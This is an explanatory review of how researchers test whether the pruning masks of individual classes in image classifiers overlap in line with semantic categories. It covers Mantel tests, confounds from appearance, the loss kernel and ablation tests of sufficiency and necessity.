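If there are no ties, and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the correlation for n pairs is

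ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose we have only four pairs, with made-up overlaps:

| Pair | Path similarity | Rank | Overlap | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile, truck | 0.33 | 1 | 0.34 | 3 | 4 |
| Cat, dog | 0.20 | 2 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| Deer, horse | 0.14 | 3 | 0.35 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat, truck | 0.06 | 4 | 0.29 | 4 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. When pairs tie, as in the WordNet table, we give them their average rank and calculate an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

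The usual way of calculating a p-value assumes that the pairs are independent. But the 45 pairs come from only ten masks, and each mask is in nine of them. If random variation gives the truck mask an unusually low overlap with everything, nine numbers fall at once. The Mantel test takes this into account by shuffling the classes instead of the pairs:

1. Calculate the correlation between overlap and similarity over the 45 pairs.
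2. Shuffle the class names attached to the masks, so that the cat mask might become "ship" and the dog mask "frog". Each mask keeps all its overlaps with the other masks.
3. Calculate the correlation again with the shuffled names.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of all the correlations, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one.

Brust and Denzler used a shuffled baseline in which they assigned the classes to the wrong places in WordNet, and the correlation between meaning and appearance disappeared. A Mantel test repeats this kind of shuffle many times to show how high the correlation can get by chance.

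### Animals and vehicles

CIFAR-10 has six animals and four vehicles. In the WordNet table, any two animals or any two vehicles are at most 8 links apart, while every animal is at least 12 links from every vehicle. Masks that reflect only this split will therefore seem to match WordNet closely.

Suppose two animal masks or two vehicle masks always overlap by 0.35, and an animal mask and a vehicle mask always overlap by 0.28. These overlaps contain no information about which animals are related, but their Spearman correlation with path similarity is still 0.87. If the overlaps vary at random, but every same-category overlap stays above every cross-category overlap, the average correlation is still about 0.75.

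Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give the correlation of 0.87 a p-value of less than one in a trillion, but the Mantel test gives about 0.005. There are only 210 ways to choose which four of the ten classes are the vehicles, and all the shuffles that choose the same four give the same correlation. The real choice gives the highest correlation, so the p-value is 1/210, which is the lowest that the split alone can give, however clear it is. This is good evidence that the masks separate animals from vehicles, but not that they reflect anything finer.

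We should expect this split in almost any decent image classifier. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) examined several ImageNet classifiers in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* and found that more than 98% of the mistakes were within one of two large groups, natural objects or artifacts. Filus and Żarski found that the last-layer weights of a ResNet18 already formed groups of animals and artifacts after five passes through the training data. Vehicles have straighter edges than animals and usually appear on roads, on water or in the sky, so a network could produce the split without representing meaning.

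A split between animals and vehicles is semantic alignment, but it is only one distinction. To test for others, we can shuffle animals only with other animals and vehicles only with other vehicles. Every shuffle then keeps the split, so the split can't produce a low p-value.

The four vehicle names can be assigned in 24 ways, but only 12 differ, because automobile and truck have the same WordNet distances to the other two vehicles. The lowest possible p-value from the vehicles alone is therefore 1/12, or 0.083. The six animals have 360 different arrangements, so their p-value can be as low as 0.003. But WordNet's closest pair of animals is bird and frog, so a network could sort the animals sensibly and still fail this test. It would be worth repeating the test with human similarity ratings. CIFAR-100 would allow a more detailed test because it has many more classes on each side of the split.

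### Correlations for a single class

A study can also calculate a correlation for one class at a time. For cats, it would rank the nine other classes by their WordNet similarity to cats, rank them again by how much their masks overlap with the cat mask, and correlate the two rankings. With only nine pairs, the Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Testing all ten classes also makes it more likely that at least one correlation will be high by chance.

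The split between animals and vehicles affects these correlations too. If the cat mask overlaps more with every animal mask than with any vehicle mask, and the order is otherwise random, the average correlation for cats is about 0.78; the equivalent figure for trucks is 0.68. Stefański and colleagues report correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 for cats and deer, slightly below what a clean split alone would produce. They report no significance test.

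### Random groups of classes

Researchers can test whether meaning matters by repeating an experiment with groups that have no common meaning. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, did this with a simple network without convolutional layers. They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and merged the 1,000 classes into ten groups of similar size. One version used meaningful groups such as dogs, other mammals, and plants and food. The other grouped classes by the last digit of their number in the dataset, which mixed unrelated things. They trained and pruned a network on each version four times.

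Accuracy rose above 36% on the meaningful groups but never above 13% on the random groups, where guessing would give about 10%. Pruning improved accuracy only for the meaningful groups. In the masks for those groups, many first-layer units kept weights from pixels that were close together, similar to the small patches that units in a convolutional network take as input. The weights kept for the random groups were scattered as if the researchers had pruned at random.

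Two mixed versions had results in between. In one, five groups were meaningful and five were random. In the other, half the classes in each group belonged together and the rest were random. The patterns in the masks weakened as the groups became less meaningful.

So the way we group the classes can strongly affect a mask, even when the pictures are the same. But each network had one mask for all ten groups, so the experiment doesn't test whether the masks of related classes overlap. Pellegrini and Biroli think the network mostly memorised the random groups because it couldn't find features that distinguished them. They found similarly scattered masks when they trained on only a small part of the original data. The masks may therefore depend on whether the network can learn the task, and meaningful groups are easier to learn.

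A version for class-specific masks could use CIFAR-100. We could make one mask for sharks and trout and another for rays and flatfish, which all belong to the fish superclass, and measure their overlap. We could then do the same with random groups, such as sharks and clocks for one mask and roses and buses for the other. If the fish masks don't overlap more than the random ones, shared meaning isn't increasing the overlap. If they do, we still have to check that the subnetworks are about equally accurate, because a subnetwork that failed to learn "shark or clock" could have a noisy mask that overlaps little with any other.

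### Holding appearance fixed

Cats and dogs are both small furry animals that people photograph indoors. If their masks overlap, we would like to know whether the overlap is larger than their appearance predicts. A partial Mantel test tries to answer this. Let r_om be the correlation between overlap and meaning, r_oa the one between overlap and appearance, and r_ma the one between meaning and appearance. The partial correlation is

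(r_om − r_oa × r_ma) / √((1 − r_oa²)(1 − r_ma²))

We then shuffle the class names on the masks as before and recalculate the partial correlation each time.

Suppose overlap correlates at 0.60 with meaning and 0.70 with appearance, and meaning and appearance correlate at 0.75. The partial correlation between overlap and meaning, controlling for appearance, is only 0.16, so appearance accounts for most of the match. Now suppose we measure appearance badly, by comparing pixels, and it correlates at only 0.25 with overlap and 0.23 with meaning. The partial correlation is then 0.58, almost as high as the original 0.60. We couldn't conclude from this that the masks follow meaning rather than appearance, because the test barely took appearance into account.

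A measure based on network features would remove more of the effect of appearance, but it could also remove some of the effect of meaning. It's probably best to report results with both kinds of measure.

The measure of appearance should also come from a different network than the masks. If two subnetworks confuse cats and dogs because they share weights, controlling for those confusions would remove part of the effect we want to study. Bersch and colleagues had a similar concern, because eight of the 35 networks they tested had helped define their distance measure. If this had caused their result, those eight should have lost the most accuracy. They lost 15.4 points on average, less than the 17.2 lost by related networks that hadn't contributed, but more than the 13.3 lost by unrelated ones.

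The most useful pairs of classes are those that look alike but differ in meaning, or look different but are close in meaning. Birds and airplanes both appear against the sky but are 14 links apart in WordNet, while birds and horses look very different but are only 7 links apart. If the bird mask overlapped more with the horse mask than with the airplane mask, appearance would be hard to use as an explanation. CIFAR-10 has few such pairs, so a study would need a dataset with more classes.

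### Repeated runs and choices made in advance

A match in one network could come from its random starting weights. Researchers should make the full set of masks from several random starts, calculate the overlaps separately for each start, and test the average. Five starts would give 225 overlaps, but all for the same ten classes, so the extra runs would reduce noise without showing that the result holds for other classes.

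Researchers also have to choose a layer and a sparsity level. Stefański and colleagues plotted correlations by sparsity, layer depth and stage of training, and separately for four classes. These plots are useful for exploring, but the highest correlation is likely to be partly luck. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%. Neighbouring layers and sparsity levels have similar masks, so the tests are not independent and the probability would be lower, though it could still be well above 5%.

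The simplest solution is to choose one layer and one sparsity level before looking at the overlaps. Another is to include the search over layers and sparsity levels in the Mantel test. After each shuffle, we calculate the correlation for every combination of layer and sparsity level and keep the highest. We then compare the highest correlation in the unshuffled data with these maximums.

The same applies to the measure of semantic similarity. If a researcher compares mask overlap with WordNet, CLIP and superclasses but reports only the best match, that result should be judged as the best of three tests.

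### When the groups already contain the meaning

A test is circular if its result is built into the procedure. For its CIFAR-100 experiment, *Routing the Lottery* derived the eight clusters from the class names before making any masks.

One cluster contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. The researchers chose to create a subnetwork for flowers, so its existence can't show that pruning discovers semantic categories. The clusters would have been just as meaningful if pruning had chosen the weights at random. The experiment does test whether masks for such clusters can work well, which is a separate and reasonable question.

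Comparing the overlap between the eight masks would be a less circular test, because the clustering doesn't guarantee, for example, that the mask for mammals overlaps more with the one for aquatic animals than with the one for vehicles. The comparison would still be rough, because eight clusters give only 28 pairs and some clusters are mixed.

The CIFAR-10 comparison avoids this problem. Each class has its own mask, and nothing in the pruning procedure indicates that cats are more like dogs than like trucks. The comparison uses WordNet only after the masks are complete. A similar test on CIFAR-100 would make 100 separate masks, group them by overlap alone, and then compare those groups with the superclasses.

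### A checklist for a claimed match

- Did the researchers make the masks without grouping the classes by meaning first?
- Did they choose the layer, the sparsity level and the measure of meaning in advance, or correct for trying several?
- Did they correct the overlaps for chance if they compared layers or sparsity levels?
- Does the p-value come from shuffling classes, or does it treat every pair as independent?
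- Is there still a match among the animals alone?
- Do masks for random groups of classes overlap less, even when their subnetworks are about as accurate?
- Does the match remain after holding appearance fixed, using a good measure from another network?
- Does it appear again with new starting weights?

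## What the comparisons have found in image classifiers

At least five papers compare class-specific masks, or similar lists of important channels, with what the classes are. They use different networks, pictures and kinds of evidence:

| Source | Network and pictures | What it compares | Evidence of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefański and colleagues | Small GhostNet, CIFAR-10 | Weight masks for 10 classes | Correlation with WordNet |
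| Wang and colleagues | Three classifiers, ImageNet | Channel gates for 1,000 classes | Named groups on a map |
| Hu and colleagues | Four classifiers, ImageNet and Places365 | Channel masks for every class | Overlap with mistaken classes |
| *DRNet* | Five-layer network, MNIST | Important channels for 10 digits | Digits with similar shapes |
| Sayyed and Restuccia | VGG16, CIFAR-100 | Channels that respond to each class | Two pairs of classes |

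### Correlation with WordNet

Stefański and colleagues ranked pairs of CIFAR-10 classes by mask overlap and by path similarity in WordNet, and correlated the two rankings as pruning went on. In the shallow and middle layers, the correlation rose until pruning had removed 20–35% of the weights, and then fell. In the deep layers, it started low and rose until pruning had removed about 55%. They conclude that moderate pruning improves semantic organisation in the early layers, and that deep layers become more semantic as higher-level features develop.

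The researchers also compared stages of training. Early on, the correlations were weak and fell with depth. Later they rose, especially in the middle and deep layers, which the researchers interpret as semantic structure emerging gradually. However, pruning continues during training, so later masks are also sparser. Unless the comparison held sparsity fixed, the increase in sparsity alone could explain the trend.

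A rank correlation can be high even when the overlaps hardly differ. In the shallow layers, the average overlap was about 0.86, compared with 0.89 for cats and dogs, 0.88 for deer and horses, and 0.87 for automobiles and trucks. Two masks of the same size with overlap J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their kept weights. So the cat and dog masks share about 94% of their kept weights in these layers, and an average pair shares about 92%.

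The differences were larger in the deep layers, where the average overlap was about 0.31. Pairs among the cat, dog, deer and horse classes overlapped by 0.33–0.36, and unrelated pairs by 0.27–0.31. So two of these mammal classes share 50–53% of their deep weights, while unrelated classes share 43–47%. Without repeated runs or error bars, we can't tell whether 0.33 is reliably higher than 0.31.

Small differences in layer density could produce the same pattern. All the masks keep the same total number of weights, but they may divide them differently between layers. Two random masks that each keep 50% of a layer overlap by 0.33, and two that each keep 45% overlap by 0.29. If the four mammal masks kept slightly more of the deep layers than the other masks did, all six mammal pairs would overlap more by chance alone. Correcting each pair for its own chance overlap would remove this effect.

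The group also doesn't fit WordNet especially well. Its four members are all furry, four-legged animals, and it leaves out birds and frogs, the closest pair of animals in WordNet. The vehicles formed a weaker group, and Stefański and colleagues suggest this is because they don't look much alike, apart from automobiles and trucks. If so, the overlap depends on appearance, since airplanes and ships are as much vehicles as trucks are, and WordNet puts all four vehicle classes far from any animal.

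The correlations for single classes support the same conclusion. They were 0.6–0.7 for cats and deer, and grew with pruning and depth, but were only 0.2–0.3 for airplanes and trucks. Stefański and colleagues conclude that related classes keep overlapping structures while distant ones evolve independently. But the low correlation for trucks means only that ranking the other classes by their overlap with the truck mask gives a different order from ranking them by their WordNet similarity to trucks. The truck mask could still overlap heavily with all nine other masks.

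If the truck and airplane masks showed a clean split between vehicles and animals, their correlations would average about 0.68. The observed correlations of 0.2–0.3 suggest that neither mask shows such a split. The ten masks therefore seem to contain a group of mammals but no clear group of vehicles.

### A map of 1,000 subnetworks

Wang and colleagues studied far more classes. They described each of 1,000 ImageNet subnetworks by its gate values and plotted them with UMAP, which tries to place similar items close together on a flat map. They then divided the subnetworks into 25 clusters and named three members of each of eleven groups that stood out.

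Most of these groups fit a category. Two contain dogs, three contain birds, one has a French loaf, a cheeseburger and a hot dog, and another has a beer bottle, a cocktail shaker and a coffee mug. Others fit less well. Tree frogs appear with iguanas and Komodo lizards, although frogs are amphibians, and ostriches appear with kangaroos and koalas. Another group combines airliners with two kinds of building, lighthouses and boathouses, but photographs of all three often have a lot of sky or water in them.

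All eleven groups could also be groups of similar-looking pictures. Small birds usually sit on branches, and the three foods are all brown bread or buns. Wang and colleagues judged the match by eye and don't report a numerical test.

Three example members are weak evidence that a cluster matches a semantic category. With 1,000 classes in 25 clusters, the average cluster has 40. About 120 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so a random group of 40 would contain about five, enough to pick three as examples. Full membership lists would show how pure the clusters are. With ImageNet's 499,500 pairs of classes, researchers could also use a Mantel test to look for much finer distinctions than CIFAR-10 allows.

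### Overlap by layer and with mistaken classes

Hu and colleagues measured the average Jaccard overlap between channel masks in each layer of four networks. In VGG16, which passes information straight from one layer to the next, overlap was above roughly 90% in the first seven layers and lower after that. The other three have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it. In ResNet50, overlap started to fall at the fourth layer and was lowest between the eleventh and fourteenth, before the end of the network. In DenseNet121 it was low throughout, and in DARTS-Net, whose layout comes from an automatic search, it fluctuated sharply. Hu and colleagues think skip connections mix high-level information into earlier layers.

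The search settings may also explain some of the differences between networks. The setting β was 4.5 for VGG16 on ImageNet and 0.02 for ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Values above 1 favour dropping channels, and values below 1 favour keeping them. We can't compare the overlaps with chance without knowing what fraction of channels each mask keeps.

Hu and colleagues then looked at the networks' mistakes. For each class, they compared its mask with the masks of the classes that the network mistook it for, and with the masks of all other classes. The average overlaps, in percent, were:

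| Network | ImageNet, mistaken | ImageNet, other | Places365, mistaken | Places365, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 78.6 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 78.8 |
| ResNet50 | 59.4 | 57.1 | 65.5 | 60.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 53.4 | 51.4 | 44.0 | 42.0 |
| DARTS-Net | 60.0 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

Places365 is a collection of photographs of scenes, such as synagogues and waterfalls. Overlap was higher with the mistaken classes in all eight comparisons, by about 2 to 7 points. Hu and colleagues also give examples of classes with similar masks. For the bulbul, a songbird, the three most similar masks belonged to the coucal, robin and jay, also birds.

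The eight results are consistent, but they could reflect the broad distinction between natural objects and artifacts. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the mistakes of several ImageNet classifiers nearly always stayed within one of these two groups. If the same is true of these networks, almost all the mistaken classes for a bulbul are natural objects, while the "other" classes include hundreds of tools and vehicles. Masks that reflected only this distinction would still produce a gap between the mistaken classes and the others. Comparing the mistaken classes with other classes from the same half of ImageNet would be a better test.

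Some classes may also have large masks and often be predicted by mistake. If a network mislabels many kinds of picture as "jay", for example, the jay mask might contain channels that respond to many things and so overlap more with every class's mask. Hu and colleagues hold the correct class fixed, but not the mistaken one. They could check for this effect by subtracting each mistaken class's average overlap with all other classes.

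Even with these controls, a network's mistakes do not measure how similar classes are in meaning, since it may confuse two birds because they are the same colour. The result does suggest that classes the network has trouble separating share more channels, which is useful for understanding errors.

### Similar digits, and dolphins and whales

*DRNet* compares the important channels for each handwritten digit in a five-layer network. The clearest matches were 2 with 5, 6 with 9, and 7 with 9, while 1 was unlike all the others. The paper's explanation is that flipping a 5 gives a 2, turning a 6 upside down gives a 9, and erasing part of a 9 gives a 7. The paper treats these matches as evidence that the channels capture "semantic meanings", but its explanation is entirely about shape. Numerical value would not explain why 6 matched 9 more clearly than it matched 5 or 7, which are closer to it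 in value.

The shape explanation is also after the fact. Many people would have expected 3 to match 8, or 4 to match 9, and shape could have explained those pairs just as easily. The result for 1 may partly come from a difference in mask size. A 1 is often a single stroke, so it may need few channels, which would limit its Jaccard overlap with the other digits.

Sayyed and Restuccia compared dolphins with whales, and dolphins with tables, in each layer of VGG16. They counted how often each class strongly activated each channel, then marked the channel with the 20 classes, out of 100, that did so most often. They measured sharing as the number of channels marked with both classes divided by the number marked with at least one. Dolphins and whales shared more channels than dolphins and tables did. For comparison, any two classes would share about 11% by this measure if the marks were random.

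This comparison uses the channels' activity, not the subnetworks that Sayyed and Restuccia later extract, and it covers only two pairs of classes. The pairs also differ in both category and appearance. Dolphins and whales are both sea mammals and usually appear as smooth grey shapes against blue water, whereas tables share neither trait.

In another comparison, the distance between ResNet50's activity patterns for otters and seals was 0.028 in the 40th layer and 0.111 in the 49th. This fits the idea that channels become more specialised with depth, even for classes that are close in meaning.

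### The loss kernel

We can also find out, without making masks, which pictures a network treats alike. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, slightly changed the weights of a trained network many times and recorded how the loss on each picture changed. If the same changes make the network worse at two pictures, it probably relies on some of the same weights for both.

They drew the changed weights w from the distribution

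p(w) ∝ exp(−β L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here w* is the list of trained weights and L(w) is the training loss. The first term favours weights that still perform well, and the second favours weights close to w*. A larger γ keeps them closer. For Inception-v1, an ImageNet classifier, the procedure was:

1. Start 15 separate runs from the trained weights.
2. In each run, take small steps that combine random noise with a pull towards low loss and towards w*.
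3. After a warm-up, save 500 sets of weights from each run, which gives 7,500 in total.
4. Calculate the loss on 10,000 pictures for every saved set.
5. For each pair of pictures, correlate the two losses over the 7,500 sets.

The loss kernel is the table of covariances between losses, and the correlations are a rescaled version of it. If one task depends only on weights w_A and another only on weights w_B, the total loss is L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B). The exponential then splits into one factor for each set of weights, so the two sets vary independently and the covariance between the tasks' losses is zero. Adam and colleagues tested the method on a small network that did addition and division modulo 97. Covariances were close to zero between the two tasks and much larger within each task.

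On ImageNet, each picture's 30 most correlated pictures, excluding any with the same label, shared a WordNet category with it more often than chance would predict. The effect was strongest for categories of intermediate breadth and for pictures with very specific labels. A map of the pictures separated animals from things and, within the animals, had regions for dogs, primates, birds and insects. An untrained network showed almost no such structure. Animals and things began to separate by step 710 of training, and dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388.

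This is stronger evidence of alignment than the mask studies, because it covers many classes, uses a numerical comparison with WordNet and includes the untrained network as a control. But appearance also matters here. Among the closest matches, a fluffy fur coat appeared with fluffy animals, and other groups shared a round shape or a white background.

At γ = 100, neighbours tended to have similar colours. At γ = 1,300, colour mattered much less and neighbours shared WordNet categories more often. The trained network was the same in both cases, so whether it seems to group pictures by colour or by category depends partly on how far the weights can move. Pruning half of a network's weights changes it far more than these small steps do, so mask overlap might resemble the colour-based grouping. Measuring mask overlap and these neighbours on the same network would test this.

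Adam and colleagues also found a source of false matches. Noise in the last layer's weights can raise or lower the loss on all pictures with the same label together, which let them recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network after ten steps. They addressed this by removing links between pictures with the same label. Stefański and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both leave the output layer out of their masks, which avoids the most direct form of this error.

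### Active channels and texture

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes a program that finds the most active channels for each picture and calculates the Jaccard overlap between these sets of channels. The paper compares ten pictures each of ibexes, bighorn sheep, bison, oxen and cats in a late layer of InceptionV3. Bison overlapped most with oxen, and ibexes with bighorns. Both pairs are semantically close, but the animals in each pair also look alike.

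Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues then tried SRResNet, a network that turns low-resolution pictures into sharper ones and doesn't predict class labels. The masks for coral reefs and cliffs overlapped strongly, as did those for orangutans and Persian cats. They consider these pairs unrelated in meaning and attribute the overlap to texture, stony in the first pair and furry in the second.

But WordNet puts coral reefs and cliffs under geological formations, orangutans and Persian cats under placental mammals, and parachutes, the fifth class, under artifacts. The result would therefore count as semantic alignment in a comparison with WordNet, even though the network probably responded to texture. The same could happen with a classifier's masks, since classes in the same category often have similar surfaces.

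The program also shows how much pictures within a class can vary. The bison pictures formed two clusters, one from cold environments and one from hot ones, and the ox pictures divided into musk oxen and bulls. A single mask for bison has to cover both kinds of picture, so it may keep channels that respond to snow.

Some labels are wrong. Among 50 pictures labelled "tiger cat", one cluster consisted of tigers. This error would probably increase the overlap between a mask made from those pictures and the tiger mask, and the extra overlap would count as evidence of alignment in a comparison with WordNet.

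### What masks add

Active channels are much easier to find than masks, because we only have to run pictures through the network. If the overlap between active channels matches WordNet as well as the overlap between masks does, the masks add nothing to the comparison. None of the five mask papers reports comparing the two, although it would take little extra work.

One advantage of masks is that they identify the weights a class depends on, so researchers can run those weights alone or remove them and see what fails. Activations don't identify these weights, because a channel can be active without affecting the answer. The loss kernel measures whether two pictures depend on the same weights, but doesn't identify which ones. Calculating the overlap between masks doesn't make use of this advantage, since it doesn't involve running or removing any weights.

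Post-hoc masks, the loss kernel and *ChannelExplorer* all apply to a single trained network, whereas the masks in *Routing the Lottery* come from a separate training run for each class.

### Depth, broad groups and appearance

Overlap was generally higher in early layers than in late ones, although ResNet50 and DARTS-Net didn't follow a steady trend. Later features are more specific, but lower density in later layers could also explain part of the drop. In *DRNet*, for example, the VGG16 subnetwork for planes and trucks used fewer channels in later layers than in early ones.

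Broad groups, such as dogs, birds and furry mammals, also appear across the studies. They appear with different networks and different ways of choosing weights or channels, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one method. We can be fairly confident that trained classifiers use more of the same parts for some related classes than for unrelated ones.

None of the studies separates meaning from appearance. Their clearest matches are classes that share both, and where meaning and appearance would group classes differently, as with the vehicles, the digits and the fur coat, the grouping seems to follow appearance. CIFAR-100 would allow a better test, because dolphins look like sharks but the dataset groups them with beavers as aquatic mammals. In ImageNet, if the fur coat mask overlapped more with the trench coat mask than with the Persian cat mask, that would be evidence for meaning of a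 kind that none of these papers has provided.

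## Testing whether a subnetwork does the job its label names

To test whether the cat or dog mask picks out the part of the network that recognises its animal, researchers remove some of the network's weights and see what it can still do. Even a large overlap between the two masks would not show that either one does.

### Keeping a mask and removing it

Suppose we have a cat mask m for a trained network. It can have three properties:

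- **Sufficiency:** the subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ θ) still recognises cats when everything outside the mask is gone.
- **Necessity:** the rest of the network, f(x; (1 − m) ⊙ θ), no longer recognises cats. Here 1 − m is the inverted mask, with its zeros and ones swapped.
- **Selectivity:** the mask matters for cats but not for other tasks. The cat subnetwork should fail to recognise trucks, and the rest of the network should still recognise them.

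The combinations mean different things:

| Keep only the mask: cats | Keep only the mask: trucks | Remove the mask: cats | Remove the mask: trucks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Fails | Works | A separate part for cats |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Trucks need some of the cat weights, plus others |
| Works | Works | Fails | Fails | A general subnetwork that handles both |
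| Works | Fails | Works | Works | One of several ways to recognise cats |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Weights that only cats need, but not all the weights cats need |

"Works" has to mean telling cats from other things, since a subnetwork that calls every picture a cat would otherwise pass.

A cat subnetwork can easily fail on trucks because the search penalises every weight it keeps. It therefore drops weights that aren't needed to recognise cats, including many that are needed to recognise trucks. Removing the cat subnetwork's weights from the full network is a harder test. But a network that loses enough weights will fail on every class, so researchers should also try removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from each layer as a control.

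### Two additions and a multiplication

Csordás and colleagues ran these tests on networks that did arithmetic, and found the masks with their Gumbel-sigmoid search. In the two-addition experiment described earlier, a + b and c + d had separate input and output units. In a second experiment, addition and multiplication shared input and output units, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. All answers were modulo 100, so guessing would be right 1% of the time.

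The table shows percentage accuracy for the mask of the first pair, or of addition:

| Network and tasks | Mask kept: own task | Mask kept: other task | Mask removed: own task | Mask removed: other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, two additions | 100 | 1 | 20 | 94 |
| Recurrent, two additions | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Feedforward, addition and multiplication | 100 | 0 | 13 | 69 |
| Recurrent, addition and multiplication | 100 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

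Keeping only the mask gives almost the same result in all four cases, with perfect accuracy on the mask's own task and near-chance accuracy on the other. On this test alone, every mask would look like a separate module. The cases differ much more when the mask is removed. The two additions hardly depend on each other's weights, but in the recurrent network, multiplication fails almost completely without the addition weights.

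The networks also failed in different ways. When the feedforward network had only its addition mask, it tended to add even when the input called for multiplication. The recurrent network tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggests its two operations were more intertwined.

Two identical operations used mostly separate weights, but addition and multiplication shared many, especially in the input and output layers, where both have to read and write the same digits. Because of this contrast, Csordás and colleagues attribute sharing mainly to common inputs and outputs.

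To check whether the search could find shared weights, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The search then found almost perfect sharing in those layers.

They attribute the lack of sharing to the difficulty of reusing an adder. The network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send each answer to the right output. In an ordinary network, the same weights both move and transform information, so learning addition twice may be easier than learning to route both pairs through one adder.

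### Spare routes through the network

The separate input and output units could explain some of these results. Removing the mask for the first pair also removes the connections from that pair's inputs, so the network doesn't receive the numbers it has to add. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test, removing the first pair's weights only from the hidden layers. In the input and output layers, they kept every weight in a mask trained on the full task.

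In the recurrent network, accuracy was 16% on the first pair and 97% on the second. In the feedforward network, it was 7% and 62%. The hidden weights for the two pairs are therefore mostly separate too, although the feedforward result is less clear.

They then left the input and output layers unmasked and again removed the first pair's hidden weights. Accuracy was around 90% on both pairs. The network apparently had other hidden weights that could add the first pair, but those weights depended on connections that the full-task mask had removed. The researchers don't know why the network behaves this way.

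Necessity is hard to interpret because the same hidden weights seem necessary or unnecessary depending on which input and output weights remain. If an image classifier has spare routes, it might still recognise cats after we remove the weights in the cat mask, even if the full network normally uses some of those weights.

### What this means for overlap between classes

If two identical additions can have almost no weights in common, a network may do the same kind of calculation for two classes even when their masks barely overlap. And high overlap doesn't show that the calculations are similar, since addition and multiplication shared weights partly because they had the same inputs and outputs.

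The cat and dog masks, for example, could overlap just because pictures of cats and dogs look similar. The overlaps could then match WordNet fairly well without the network using any category such as "carnivore" or "animal".

The comparison with the arithmetic networks is inexact because their two pairs of numbers entered through separate units. In an image classifier, all the classes use the same pixels, and a convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image. This should encourage more sharing, but it also gives overlap between classes an obvious cause other than similar meaning.

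How much tasks share weights also depends on how much free space the network has. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained one network on 11 versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. After each version they froze the weights in use, but they always retrained the first layer from scratch. A new first layer could have undone the shuffle and let the network reuse all its later layers. But the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights while the layers had room, and sharing rose only as the layers filled up.

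The researchers could also increase sharing by changing the masks' starting probabilities. When weights already in use started with about a 0.88 probability of being kept, and unused weights with about 0.27, the tasks shared far more of the later layers. The amount of overlap therefore depended on network size and search settings, even though the tasks were the same. A small network such as the one in *Routing the Lottery* may have to share weights between classes simply because it has few to spare.

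### A mask for some examples of a task

A mask can also do a narrower job than its label suggests. Csordás and colleagues tested this with SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates simple commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into two jumps. They trained the network on all kinds of command, then froze it and trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" never appeared with other words. The subset still included commands such as "walk twice", which were enough to show how "twice" works.

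The resulting subnetwork did much worse on combinations with "jump". In a recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half the output-layer weights for the jump action. If the network had used one general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept the weights needed for "jump twice". The researchers concluded that the network had learned separate weights for particular combinations.

The same pattern appeared with school mathematics problems. Masks trained on easy problems, such as simple derivatives, performed worse on hard problems than masks trained on all difficulty levels, even though the rules of differentiation were the same.

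It matters which pictures researchers use to test a class mask. If nearly all the cat pictures used to find the mask were taken indoors, the subnetwork may fail on cats in the snow. Testing on new pictures from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because most of those cats will be indoors too.

### Removing one class from CIFAR-10

For images, Csordás and colleagues used the leave-one-out masks described earlier. In the layers that detect features, these masks remove the weights that only the left-out class needs.

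Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60% in a small convolutional network, depending on the class, and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. Each class therefore seems to depend heavily on some weights that the other nine can do without. Accuracy on the missing class fell less when the small network was trained without dropout, so this dependence is partly a result of training.

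The search may exaggerate the effect. When it leaves out airplanes, none of its pictures has the label "airplane", so raising the airplane score with the other scores unchanged can only increase the loss. The search may therefore remove weights that raise the airplane score, even if they are slightly useful for other classes. Leaving the airplane score out of the loss would avoid this bias.

After the airplane weights were removed, the network classified many airplanes as birds or ships. The researchers suggest that this is because all three often have a blue background. The network also mistook automobiles for trucks and trucks for automobiles when the weights for the true class were removed, and did the same with cats and dogs. Removing the weights exclusive to either cats or dogs improved accuracy on the other.

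A semantic explanation fits the confusion between cats and dogs as well as a visual one does, but it doesn't fit the confusion between airplanes and birds, because WordNet puts airplanes much closer to automobiles and trucks than to birds. If the remaining features represented the category "vehicle", we would expect the network to mistake airplanes for automobiles at least as readily as for birds. Nobody has directly tested whether blue backgrounds explain the confusion, but a simple test would be to paste the airplanes onto green fields and check whether the network still classifies them as birds.

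This experiment tests necessity and selectivity, but not sufficiency. Recognising an airplane requires the edge and texture weights used for every class, so the weights needed only for airplanes cannot detect one on their own.

### Finding the parts of a compound task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for masks for the parts of a single task, rather than for whole tasks as in the arithmetic and image experiments. They trained networks to choose the odd one out of four pictures, each containing several shapes. In one version, three pictures had one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The network had to consider both "inside" and "touching" to solve every example.

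The researchers froze the network and searched for a mask for each part of the task. They then tested the "inside" mask on two sets of examples. In the first set, the odd picture's shapes touched but neither was inside the other, and in the second, one shape was inside the other but they didn't touch. If the network handles the two parts separately, the "inside" subnetwork should do better on the first set, and the rest of the network should do better on the second.

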